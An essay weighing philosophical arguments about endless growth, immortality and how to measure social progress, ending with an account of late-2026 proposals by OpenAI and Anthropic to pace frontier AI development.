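The religious writers have a partial answer, because Francis and *Al-Mizan* both support development in poor countries. The dispute is mainly about whether further growth in rich countries helps anyone else. HIV drugs are a good test, because they would not exist without research that wealthy economies paid for. In 2000 the drugs cost over $10,000 per patient a year, far more than most Africans who needed them could afford. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered generic copies for about $350, and campaigners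 and governments then had to fight to get them to patients. Growth made the treatment possible, but getting it to poor patients also required people to decide that profit would not determine who received it.

Many of the poor would have died under restraint alone, as the critics argue, but Francis was right that growth was not enough to save them. His case for slower growth in rich countries is weakest where slower growth would also slow medical research or stop people buying poor countries' exports.

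### What someone outside the faith can accept

Francis argued that moral principles keep their value in public debate even when people express them in religious language. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, speaking from outside the faith, made a similar point in a 2001 speech. But he added that translating religious ideas into secular terms loses something, as it did when people replaced the idea of sin with that of guilt.

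One way to find what a religious objection loses when it is restated in secular terms is to imagine the secular problem solved and ask whether the believer would still object.

| Objection | What a secular person can accept | What depends on faith |
|---|---|---|
| Hubris | Nobody should fix the nature of all later people without their agreement | Fulfilment beyond human limits is God's to give |
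| Disordered desire | Endless wanting fuels contests for status and often fails to satisfy | Only God can finally satisfy human desire |
| Technocratic paradigm | Measures of efficiency leave out much that matters, and favour whoever chooses the measure | Creatures have worth because God made them |

Francis's objection to the technocratic paradigm is the easiest to restate in secular terms. If a government measured everything people cared about and gave them all a say, it would resolve most of his complaint. An atheist can also agree that a forest has value of its own, as Routley did, while disagreeing about where that value comes from.

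The objection about disordered desire can be put in secular terms fairly well, with help from the evidence on income and happiness. But the secular version then depends on that evidence. If researchers found that each new purchase made people lastingly happier, a secular critic would have to drop the objection, while a believer could still say that people had become happy with the wrong things.

The objection from hubris loses the most force without belief in God. Habermas offered a secular version, in which parents who design a child's genes gain a power over the child that no one should have over an equal. This is a strong argument against launching probes that would permanently carry one generation's values to the stars, but it has no force against an adult who chooses to live for a thousand years and imposes nothing on anyone. Leo's objection applies to her only if there is a God whose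 gift she is trying to replace.

Accepting one part of a tradition doesn't commit anyone to the rest. Francis thought that protecting nature was incompatible with justifying abortion, and Schumacher counted the large-scale employment of women in offices and factories as a sign of economic failure. A reader can reject both claims and still learn from what the two men wrote about power and craving.

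A government that serves people of many faiths and none should not forbid life-extending treatment on the grounds that death belongs to God. It can protect people who refuse the treatment, as American courts have protected the Amish. The same standard applies to Musk's wish to spread consciousness to the stars, which also rests on a belief about humanity's place in the universe, so a government needs another reason to adopt clause C.

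## Asking whether meaning needs limits and endings

Someone who chooses to live for a thousand years may harm nobody, so a government has little reason to stop her. Several secular philosophers would still warn her that an endless life would lose whatever made it worth prolonging. If they are right, and the same is true of societies, endless growth and improvement may be worth less than they seem.

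### Boredom, scarcity and loss

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a character from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir that gives her another 300 years, and by the age of 342 she is bored, cold and indifferent. She refuses a second dose and dies. Williams thought this would eventually happen to anyone:

1. People want to go on living for the sake of particular aims.
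2. If a person's character never changes, she will eventually have done everything that someone like her cares about, and will be bored.
3. If her character changes enough to prevent boredom, the later person's aims will no longer be hers, so she has no reason now to want that person's life.
4. Therefore nobody has good reason to want an endless life.

Samuel Scheffler reaches the same conclusion in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), but argues from the scarcity of time. People can't do everything, so they have to decide what is worth doing. An immortal would never run short of time and so would have little need for priorities. Scheffler doubts that someone without priorities would value anything. In the 3:16 AM interview *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, he says that much of the pressure to form values comes from our awareness that time is short.

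Martin Hägglund argues in *This Life* (2019) that caring about someone partly means trying to keep them safe, which makes sense only if they could be harmed. Nothing could be lost in an eternal life, so he thinks nobody living one could care about anything. He isn't recommending short lives, since wanting more time with people is part of loving them.

Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), taking the virtues one by one. Courage, she argued, is a way of facing death, and justice and generosity distribute food and other things people need to survive. If children could not die, their parents would matter less to them, and human relationships would become optional and playful, like those of Homer's gods.

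In a 1991 lecture published in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (2009), the philosopher Hans Jonas called the constant possibility of death a burden and its eventual certainty a blessing. Unlike a stone, which persists without doing anything, an organism has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or die. Jonas speculated that value entered the universe through this need.

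Jonas had two reasons for calling the certainty of death a blessing. First, civilisation depends on newcomers who see the world for the first time, and they need the old to make room. Second, a mind can hold only so much, so someone who lived for ever would either lose her past, and her identity with it, or live in the past and have no real present. He still thought civilisation had a duty to fight early death everywhere.

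### Endless lives that might stay worth living

Nussbaum's argument is the easiest to answer. Fischer (1999) points out in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* that people who couldn't die could still show courage when facing agony, disfigurement or separation from those they love. Their children could still come to harm, and the pain of a failed marriage might last for centuries. Ferrero (2015) notes in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality* that Nussbaum later took her argument back.

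Fischer argues, against Williams, that some pleasures are repeatable. People keep wanting music, good food and sex if they leave enough time in between. In *Death, Immortality, and Meaning in Life* (2022), Fischer also adopts a distinction between true immortality, which makes death impossible, and medical immortality, which only removes ageing and disease. By one estimate, a medically immortal person would live for about 6,000 years on average before dying in an accident or being murdered. At a constant yearly risk, about 15 per cent of such people would die in their first thousand years. Hägglund's argument doesn't apply to them because they could still die and lose what they care about.

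The philosopher Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, arguing that a few people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is a strong objection to true immortality, in which nobody could die, but a much weaker one to medical immortality, because a person who became bored could choose to die, as Elina did.

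However, the option to die is useful only to someone who can bring herself to take it. First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) cites the bioethicist Leon Kass, who thinks the slow decline of old age makes people less attached to life and death more acceptable. People who never declined might cling to lives they no longer enjoyed.

Ferrero has the best answer to Scheffler. Choices matter because they exclude one another, and this can happen however much time a person has. A father who lives abroad during his daughter's childhood can't go back to it later, even if they both live forever. Conversely, a mortal who had time to try everything she could ever do, in any order, would face no hard choices. People therefore set priorities because opportunities are scarce, and death is only one cause of that scarcity.

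Ferrero also replies to the third step of Williams's argument. People plan and take responsibility over a limited stretch of their lives, and that stretch moves as they age. A girl of 15 can sensibly want to reach 70 although she can't foresee what she will care about by then. She may have hardly any stake in who she will be in 10,000 years, but this never gives her a reason to stop living.

Technology could make even opportunities less scarce. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which AI and other advanced technologies do everything better than people can. Jobs would disappear, and many other activities would lose their point. A pill could replace exercise, and a robot might be a better parent than a person.

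Bostrom thinks people could still live well. They could have great pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole the hard way. Some purposes would also survive because they require a particular person, as when a friend wants you, and not a robot, at her wedding.

Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a monotonous life. Engineers might remove Elina's boredom without giving her anything new to do, and whether that would help her depends on whether a good life requires more than good feelings. His artificial goals also involve giving up options. A climber who could fly to the summit has to rule out flying for the climb to be an achievement, so some goods depend on such limits even in a world of plenty.

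### From a person to a civilisation

Williams's argument about boredom doesn't apply to a society that keeps producing new members, because a civilisation has no single memory that could fill up or character that could grow tired. When a child hears a famous symphony for the first time, it doesn't matter that millions of people have heard it before. His point about change applies in part, since our distant descendants may have aims that we wouldn't recognise. But people often want good lives for children whose aims differ from their own, so a change in aims is less of a reason for indifference across generations than within a single life.

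Jonas's argument about newcomers supports an enduring civilisation of mortals, but counts against one whose members hardly ever die. If the population stays at 10 billion and people live for 80 years on average, there are about 125 million births a year, and more than a fifth of the population is under 18. If they live for 6,000 years on average, there are about 1.7 million births a year, and only 0.3 per cent of the population is under 18.

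Fischer notes that settling space could make room for more births. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, about 17 per cent would be under 18 even if people lived for 6,000 years. But the population would double every 70 years, and growth at that rate must eventually stop, even in space. A society may therefore have to choose between very long lives and a steady supply of people who see the world afresh.

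Societies do face scarce opportunities. A government can't keep a planet untouched and also build cities on it, however long the government lasts. But a civilisation that never ended would still face such choices, so the choices don't show that it needs to end.

Another of Scheffler's arguments strongly supports continuation. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed, without first weighing the end of all suffering against the end of all joy.

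Many activities would also seem less worthwhile. Cancer researchers might give up, because a cure could be decades away and would help people only briefly. Fewer people would want children. Scheffler expects comfort and pleasure to lose the least appeal, but Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of his book, suggests people might become detached even from simple pleasures.

People happily work on cures they don't expect to live to see. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of others matters more to us than our own. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he combines this with his view of death and argues that our confidence in our values depends far more on other people outliving us than on our own survival.

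This is a reason to keep humanity going, but not necessarily to expand or grow. Scheffler accepts that human life will end eventually, and knowing this doesn't stop anyone from looking for a cure for cancer. People seem to need a future long enough for their projects to produce results, which one planet could provide for a very long time.

Scheffler's view also fits poorly with the call in clause A to keep every option open. He describes traditions as practices people maintain to preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime. Members see themselves as custodians of values their successors will share. If the successors are free to choose anything, they may abandon the tradition, and a custodian could reasonably see that as a loss.

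### What a civilisation can complete

Some philosophers think a life needs an ending for a different reason: only an ending can make it a complete story. David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the value of a life isn't just the sum of its moments, because later events can change what earlier ones mean. Imagine two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by many happy ones. One divorces and finds someone else, while the other learns from the troubles and repairs the marriage. Even if both are equally happy at every moment, Velleman thinks the second life may be better, because its bad years led to the good ones.

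The same could apply to a history. Suppose one generation goes hungry to build canals. In one version the canals feed its descendants, and in another they silt up and the descendants get rich from an unrelated invention. Total wellbeing could be the same in both, but most people would rather have built the canals in the first version.

The comparison is imperfect because the people who suffered are not the ones who benefited. Fischer adds that no individual or group writes a narrative for the whole species. It seems safe to make the more modest claim that the success of people's own projects often depends on what strangers do later. For example, builders started Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and stopped in the sixteenth century, and others finished it in 1880.

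Completing something doesn't have to end history. Ferrero compares a life to music whose harmonies keep resolving while the piece goes on. Similarly, health workers had eradicated smallpox by 1980 and could then turn to other diseases.

Kieran Setiya draws a distinction in *Midlife* (2017) that helps answer whether an endless series of improvements can also succeed as a whole. Some activities, such as walking home, aim at an end state and finish when they reach it. Others, such as going for a stroll or spending time with friends, have no end state. Setiya thinks that people who value only the first kind are in trouble, because their satisfaction always lies in the future or the past, and each success removes something that gave their lives purpose.

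Eradicating a disease is a task that can be completed, like walking home. Making the world better is more like strolling, which has no end point, so an endless series of improvements can't succeed by being finished, as a cathedral project can. It can still go well at every point, as long as people value the work itself and the lives it makes possible. If they value each year only as a step to a better one, they will always be waiting for what they value, which is close to Immanuel Kant's worry about endless progress.

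### Goods that open options exclude

Keeping every option open means giving up some goods that are available only to people who commit themselves. Suppose a couple would gain 30 units of benefit from a marriage that both treat as binding, since each could then move abroad or leave a job for the other without fear. In return, they would have to give up the freedom to leave, which would spare them a loss of 100 if the marriage turned out badly. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, the freedom is worth 20 on average and they should bind themselves. If it is 40 per cent, the freedom is worth 40 and they shouldn't.

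In Kreps's model, a diner is never worse off with a longer menu, but no dish depends on removing the others. Marriage and some vocations do depend on giving up alternatives. A monk who renews his vows every year may do the same work as one who has taken them for life, but only the second has committed his life to it. People who found a town together need to know that their fellow founders won't leave after the first bad harvest.

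Some evidence suggests that people overrate the freedom to change their minds. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students choose one of two prints to keep. Students who could swap later liked their print less than those whose choice was final, although people generally preferred to have the chance to swap. This doesn't justify banning divorce, because a print is a small thing and being unable to leave a violent marriage is a disaster. Most commitments work well enough when leaving is difficult but possible.

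A civilisation can leave many large questions open while its members marry, take vows and found towns. Keeping options open conflicts more sharply with goods that require a whole society to commit itself. For example, parliament can't set a park aside permanently while keeping the option to sell it next year, and citizens can't rely on a right that the government treats as provisional.

### When waiting becomes a failure to choose

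Options are valuable only when somebody uses them. In the +40/−60 example, a later chooser who learned the truth but kept putting off the decision would soon lose the whole gain from waiting.

One way to tell whether someone is waiting in order to learn is to suppose that no more information will ever arrive. A person who was waiting for information would then decide, while one who would still wait has either quietly decided against acting or come to value the open option more than anything it could lead to.

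Much of the evidence about whether a society is waiting for good reasons or has stopped choosing would be public. If it has good reasons, its government can name the findings that would end a moratorium, and it pays people to look for them. A government that has stopped choosing renews the moratorium on the same grounds even after those findings come in. It also never pays out its savings fund for later generations, and it keeps land reserved for a city until nobody wants to build one anymore.

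A long reflection of 10,000 years would last about 400 generations, and nearly all of those people would die before the choice they were preparing for. On Setiya's view, their lives need not be wasted, because they could value thinking together for its own sake. But any of them who wanted to help found a new world would die before they could.

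## Checking the measure behind steady improvement

Clause D of the charter tells governments to fix the worst remaining problems each year. Even people who value that work for its own sake, as Setiya recommends, need a way to tell whether it is going well. The charter's seventh premise is that people can measure improvement without agreeing on a goal.

Suppose a country's statisticians publish four figures, invented here.

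| Measure | Last year | This year | Better year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $30,000 | $31,000 | This year |
| Total wellbeing (population × average score out of 10) | 10 million × 6.0 = 60 million | 9.8 million × 6.1 = 59.8 million | Last year |
| Average score of the worst-off tenth | 3.0 | 3.2 | This year |
| Original forest still standing | 50% | 49% | Last year |

People could accept all four figures and still disagree about whether the country had improved. If the statisticians average the percentage changes with equal weights, the resulting index rises by about 1.9 per cent. It falls if they give the forest more than about 4.8 times the weight of each of the other measures. No survey of forests or incomes can determine the right weight, so a government that publishes a single index has made a value judgement.

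A year in which all four measures rose would be easier to judge, because anyone who cared about only these four things could call it an improvement. But if the measures moved independently and each was equally likely to rise or fall, all four would move in the same direction in only one year out of eight.

### The people who do the work

In his 1794 essay *The End of All Things*, Immanuel Kant argued that endless improvement rules out contentment. Woo (2024) explains in *Examining a Late Development in Kant's Conception of Our Moral Life* that Kant had earlier described morality as endless progress towards perfection, continuing after death. In the essay, he objected that a person's present state "will always remain an ill compared with a better one", so endless progress would also be an endless series of ills.

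Kant was writing about a person's moral progress, but his argument also applies to a society whose members judge each year by the next. If the society gains 2 units a year, it is always 2 units below next year's level. It is also always 2 units above last year's, which is the comparison Kelly makes. So Kant's argument shows that looking ahead can spoil people's contentment, but not that their present state is bad. By 1797 Kant had found that the awareness of having done one's duty could be a source of contentment without any such comparison.

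The Russian writer Alexander Herzen thought endless progress was unfair to the people who work for it. In *From the Other Shore* (1850), written after the failed revolutions of 1848, a speaker in a dialogue asks whom people are working for if progress is the goal. *Alexander Herzen's radical liberalism* (2022) quotes the passage, which compares the living to caryatids, carved figures that support a floor for others to dance on some day. The speaker argues that because progress is infinite, as much always remains ahead as at the beginning, calls an infinitely distant end a trap, and wants a closer one, such as the labourer's wage or pleasure in the work.

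Whether Herzen's image of the living as caryatids is accurate depends on how much they get to keep. Suppose each generation gives up 10 units so that the next receives 15. The first generation loses 10, but every later one receives 15, gives up 10 and ends up 5 ahead. The image fits all of them only if each generation has to pass on everything it receives.

*The Invisible Future* (2025) warns against reading the passage as a liberal's protest, which is how the philosopher Isaiah Berlin presented it to English readers. The same speaker expects a revolution in which the innocent and the guilty die together. Herzen also admitted that he couldn't say what socialism would be like, and said Columbus would never have sailed if he had demanded to know where he was going. This is a problem for Popper's view that blueprints lead to violence, because revolutionaries without a blueprint can also demand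 enormous sacrifices. Without a blueprint, nobody can check whether those sacrifices are bringing the goal any closer.

The German critic Walter Benjamin was more concerned with people who had already died. In *On the Concept of History* (1940), he imagined an angel who looks back at the past and sees a single catastrophe piling up rubble, while a storm that we call progress blows him into the future. Benjamin thought historians sympathise with the victors, and that every cultural treasure owes its existence to the drudgery of forgotten people as well as to its creators.

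Walter Benjamin blamed Germany's Social Democrats for believing that humanity itself was progressing, not just its knowledge and abilities, and that this progress was endless and unstoppable. He thought that nothing had corrupted German workers as much as the belief that they were swimming with the tide, and that fascism benefited because its opponents treated progress as the normal course of history.

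Benjamin's complaint also exposes a flaw in common measures. Suppose nine people have a wellbeing of 6 and one has a wellbeing of 1. If the tenth person dies of neglect, the average rises from 5.5 to 6, and the lowest score rises from 1 to 6. A government can avoid this error by following the same people from year to year and counting deaths as losses. It still can't compensate the dead, so Benjamin would not have been satisfied.

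### Progress without limits

The American historian Christopher Lasch argued in *The True and Only Heaven* (1991) that the modern idea of progress appealed to people mainly by promising steady improvement with no end in sight, rather than utopia. He thought this promise was based on desires that no amount of wealth would satisfy. If he was right, protopia is a version of the old faith in progress, not an alternative to it. Lasch preferred the outlook of people who accept limits, and he distinguished hope, which can survive disappointment, from the optimism of those who expect things to keep getting better.

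The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called the belief in unlimited progress a modern myth. He pointed out that growth is a matter of fact, while progress is a value judgement. Economists can measure a 2 per cent rise in output, but they need a further argument to call it progress. Von Wright doubted that more technology and output would keep improving people's lives.

These are good reasons to question a measure that counts only growth. They don't establish where the limits should be, and communities that praised limits have often imposed the strictest ones on women and outsiders.

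### Who decides what counts as better

A measure of progress can also give one society an excuse to rule another. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if the aim was to improve them. British officials later sent Parliament regular reports on India's "moral and material progress". The reports continued through the famine of 1876–78, which killed more than five million people.

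The philosopher Amy Allen argues in *The End of Progress* (2016) that this way of thinking survives in modern critical theory, the tradition of social criticism to which Habermas belongs. Some of its leading thinkers defend their values partly by treating modern Europe as the result of a long process of learning. Allen objects that this makes other societies look as if they are at earlier stages of the same process and have more to learn than to teach.

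She distinguishes progress as a claim about the past from progress as an aim for the future. People can try to end an injustice without believing that their society is more advanced than others. Clause D is therefore compatible with her criticism, provided that the people affected help decide which problems are worst. Her criticism would apply more strongly to a government that ranked every country on one scale and then intervened in the lowest-ranked.

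Rahel Jaeggi, a German philosopher in the same tradition, defends the idea of progress in *Progress and Regression*. She thinks a society progresses by solving its problems and learning from the attempt, with no final goal, and regresses when something blocks this learning. A society can therefore tell that it is moving away from a problem without knowing where it will end up.

A dictator could call dissent a problem and solve it with prisons. Jaeggi can reply that imprisoning critics is regression because it prevents a society from learning what else is wrong. This is a good reply, and it gives governments something to check besides results, such as whether critics can speak and whether officials change course when a policy fails. But it doesn't settle which year in the table was better, because two open, well-informed societies could learn from all their mistakes and still weight the forest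 differently.

### Small steps and distant peaks

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare two societies without knowing what a perfect one looks like. Kamm explains in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen thought we can likewise judge a Picasso against a Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture is. Sen also thought an incomplete ranking was good enough. People can agree that ending a famine makes a country more just while disagreeing about its tax rates.

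A. John Simmons, a defender of Rawls, replied in 2010 that a gain in justice now can lead away from a fully just society. If justice is like height on a mountain range, a climber who always goes up may reach the top of a small hill and have no way to go higher. Simmons thought people can't tell which gains are worth having unless they also know where the highest peak is.

Suppose six possible societies stand in a row, and people can move only to a neighbouring one. The societies score 5, 7, 6, 3, 9 and 12 for how good they are. If people start at 5 and accept only improvements, they move to 7 and stop, because both neighbours are worse. To reach 12, they would have to go through 6 and then 3, which is worse than where they started.

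If each step takes a generation, the four generations after the one at 7 would live at 6, 3, 9 and 12, a total of 30, compared with 28 if they all stayed at 7. Crossing the valley therefore gives a higher total by the time the first generation reaches 12, but the generations at 6 and 3 are worse off than if everyone had stayed, and they resemble Herzen's caryatids.

The climber's knowledge matters even more. Suppose she can't see beyond the valley, the last two heights might both be 2 instead of 9 and 12, and nobody could climb back. With ten generations living at the final stop, the crossing is worthwhile on average only if the chance of finding 9 and 12 is above about 56 per cent.

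Some real changes have to be made all at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in 1967, because letting drivers switch one at a time would have been a disaster. However, Swedes knew what to expect, since their neighbours already drove on the right.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus developed the landscape idea in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Gaus (2018) illustrated it with a society that can leave each of four matters (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs) to markets, officials or voters. This gives 81 possible societies, and with ten such matters there would be 59,049. In his example, the present society scores 50 for justice and the ideal 100. Letting voters decide on public goods would bring society closer to the ideal but lower its score to 40, because the rich would dominate the voting. Letting officials set incomes would raise the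 score to 60 but move society further from the ideal.

These conflicts arise because institutions affect one another. If the merits of each institution didn't depend on the others, people could improve them one at a time and never get stuck. Gaus thinks that when many institutions interact, people will almost certainly have to choose between a nearby gain and a distant ideal. He doubts that anyone can judge a society very different from their own, and he expects people's idea of the ideal to change as they approach it. *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) summarizes his advice as saying that people should probably pursue the nearby gain.

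Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026), in *Pursuing social progress*, tested both strategies by computer. They created thousands of random landscapes, each a grid of 33 by 33 squares, and sent 1.25 million simulated climbers of each type across them. One type always moved to the highest neighbouring square and stopped when none was higher than its own. The other was given the location of the highest peak and moved to the highest of the three neighbouring squares closest to it.

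Only 35 per cent of the climbers who always went up reached the highest peak. On average they stopped at about 73 per cent of its height. All the climbers who aimed for the highest peak reached it, but 17 per cent of their steps went down.

The results changed when some squares were impassable. Then 31 per cent of the climbers who only went up reached the highest peak, compared with 67 per cent of those who aimed for it. But climbers who aimed for the peak and missed it ended lower on average, at about 37 per cent of its height, compared with 56 per cent for unsuccessful climbers who only went up. About 6 per cent of all those who aimed for the peak finished lower than they had started, which never happened to those who only went up.

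Hankins and colleagues point out that their first test was very generous to the ideal, because the climbers knew where it was and it never moved. The simulation also assumed that all the climbers agreed on the height of every square. Wiens (2017) had warned that the navigation metaphor can blind people as well as help them, and this assumption is a good example. In the country with four measures, going from last year to this year is a step up for someone who counts income and a step down for someone who counts forest. Sen, Simmons and Gaus disagree about how to climb, but people who use different measures disagree about the heights themselves.

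### The record of leaps and small steps

Defenders of protopia can reply that small steps are best when nobody can predict far ahead, because people find mistakes early. If a country tries a reform in one of 50 equally populated provinces and the reform fails, it harms at most a fiftieth of the population. Popper also argued that people agree on harms more readily than on ideals. Focusing on harms reduces the disagreement about measures but doesn't remove it. Nearly everyone thinks cholera is bad, but people disagree about whether a lost forest is worse than a lost job.

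Large leaps have a bad record. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. In Forethought's essay on viatopia, MacAskill agrees that utopian plans have gone badly. He notes that many of the ideal societies imagined since Plato's *Republic* now look dystopian, and he expects our descendants to find our ideal societies abhorrent too.

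Small steps can also prolong an evil. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1834, it forced most of the freed people to keep working for their former owners, largely without pay, for up to six years. Protests and abuses led the colonies to end the scheme in 1838, two years early. Antigua had instead freed everyone at once in 1834. Popper's method helps people find out what works, but it doesn't justify delay once they know that a practice is wrong.

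### Which problem comes first

MacAskill objects that protopia gives no way to rank the problems superintelligence would bring. He also worries that protopia might encourage people to take short-term gains at the expense of the long term.

The objection about ranking is too strong, because protopians can rank problems by the harm they expect to prevent. Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. Bed nets would save 200,000 lives. A treaty would reduce the chance of a pandemic that kills all 8 billion people by one in 10,000. That would save 800,000 lives on average, so the treaty comes first. But if the true reduction is one in a million, the treaty would save only 8,000 lives on average, and the bed nets come first.

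Viatopia doesn't remove this uncertainty. Its supporters would also have to estimate how each project changes the chance of a near-best future, which is harder than estimating deaths. They have a better reason to consider the long term, but their ranking of projects isn't necessarily more reliable.

One reader asked MacAskill for examples of the two views recommending different actions, since piecemeal reformers already work on many of his societal primary goods. The clearest cases are problems that can no longer be fixed by the time they harm anyone. For example, nobody is suffering yet from companies claiming other star systems, so a protopian who starts with the most urgent evils might put off writing rules for such claims. A supporter of viatopia would want the rules in place before the first launch.

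Supporters of the two views could also disagree about an offer that makes every year better. Suppose a company promises excellent free medical care run by its AI, in return for permanent control of a country's hospitals and health data. Someone who compares each year with the last might accept. A supporter of viatopia would probably refuse, because later people couldn't choose a different arrangement.

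A protopian could also refuse, if she counted the loss of future choices as one of today's worst problems. This seems sensible and would remove much of the practical disagreement. But she would then be judging the present partly by what it allows later, so she would need a view about which options later people should have.

The speed of change is a harder problem for protopians. If advanced AI led to ten major changes a year and each took three years to assess, reformers would be assessing about 30 at any time and would struggle to tell which change had caused which effect. Protopians therefore have their own reason to want slower change, whatever they think about the distant future.

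## Redrafting the proposal with its assumptions stated

Governments could make the four-clause charter more transparent by stating its assumptions in the text, where people who reject them can object. The redraft below is an illustration, and all its numbers except the one-eighth limit are invented.

| Clause | Original wording | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| A | Keep every option open for later generations. | Leave each irreversible step on an agreed list to an elected assembly of the signatory countries. The assembly may approve a step once independent inspectors confirm that it can still stop the project. It may not approve anything that would end free elections. Bans on these steps lapse after 25 years unless the assembly renews them. |
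| B | Raise output as fast as safety allows. | Let countries with widespread extreme poverty grow as fast as they can. Elsewhere, let energy use grow by more than 5 per cent in a year only if emissions and forest loss fell the year before. |
| C | Settle other star systems. | Test self-copying machines on the Moon before using them anywhere else. Use at most one-eighth of the solar system's materials. Send self-copying probes to other stars only if three-quarters of the assembly agrees, and leave at least 30 per cent of nearby star systems untouched. |
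| D | Each year, fix the worst remaining problems. | Each year, publish separate figures for early deaths, severe suffering, poverty and lost habitat. Rank problems by expected harm, and count a permanent loss of choices as a harm. Let voters set the weights every five years. |

Fewer governments would sign the new version because it gives them more to disagree with, but those that did would know what they had agreed to.

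### Who chooses, and within what limits

Once clause A names an assembly, people can estimate how likely it is to refuse a harmful step and compare that with the break-even chance, which they can't do for "later generations". But naming one chooser excludes others, and the assembly may be corrupt or powerless by the time it has to decide.

The conditions for handing over the option also matter. Parents who leave money to a daughter "when she turns 25" set a condition anyone can check, though some 25-year-olds are still reckless. "When she is mature" fits their purpose better, but it gives the trustee who judges her maturity power over her. The inspectors in clause A would have some of the same power.

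Today's governments can also limit what the assembly may choose. In 1977, the economist Bengt Holmström studied delegating a decision to a person who knows more but has somewhat different aims, and *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) restates his result. Giving that person discretion puts their knowledge to use, but it also lets them pursue their own aims.

Suppose that, by our standards, the right share of nearby star systems to settle is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The assembly will know the right figure but want to settle 30 percentage points more, or everything if that would exceed 100. In Holmström's model, the best limit is then a cap of 70 per cent. The assembly gets its way when the right figure is 40 or less, and otherwise settles 70 per cent. In those capped cases the right figure averages 70, so the cap is correct on average.

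The table assumes that harm grows with the square of the error, on a scale where an error of 100 points costs 1,000.

| Extra share the assembly wants | Best cap | Average harm with no cap | Average harm with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90% | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| 30 points | 70% | 72 | 54 |
| 50 points | 50% | 167 | 83 |

Fixing the share at 50 per cent today would give a loss of 83 in every row. The best range narrows as the difference in aims grows, and at a difference of 50 points the assembly should have no discretion. More generally, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that letting the better-informed person choose anything within a range is best when the two sides' aims are similar enough.

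A cap is useful only if people can predict which way the assembly's aims will differ. If the assembly wanted to settle too little, a cap would do nothing. Narrow limits also discourage learning, since an assembly that can choose only one figure has no reason to study the question. Ball and Gao find that when the difference in aims is small, forbidding the choice an uninformed chooser would make can help, because it gives her more to gain from finding out the truth.

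### Two conditional limits from late 2026

The redrafted clause B lets growth speed up only if rich countries pass a test. In November 2026, two AI companies proposed similar limits. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, presents these limits as a way for humanity to keep control of its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

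OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most techniques for building AI use the intelligence that models gain by learning to predict a very large body of text.

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw problems with this one. He explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A cap on perplexity would push companies to put more effort into that stage. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among openly released models with the same perplexity, capabilities still improved about half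 as fast as at the frontier of such models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which he considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

OpenAI also did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. It left how far AI should exceed human intelligence to "society", which is no more specific than "later generations". In a 2026 commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is harsh for a first proposal, but he will be right if nobody supplies the missing details.

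Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acted alone in delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what its makers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, said the company was also moving many researchers to safety work.

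Critics thought the delay was much too small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecasting model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, so a short wait for every model can achieve more than a longer one that happens once. Lifland's estimate for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require is about two months.

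The mathematician Olle Häggström calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models would gain humanity only 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

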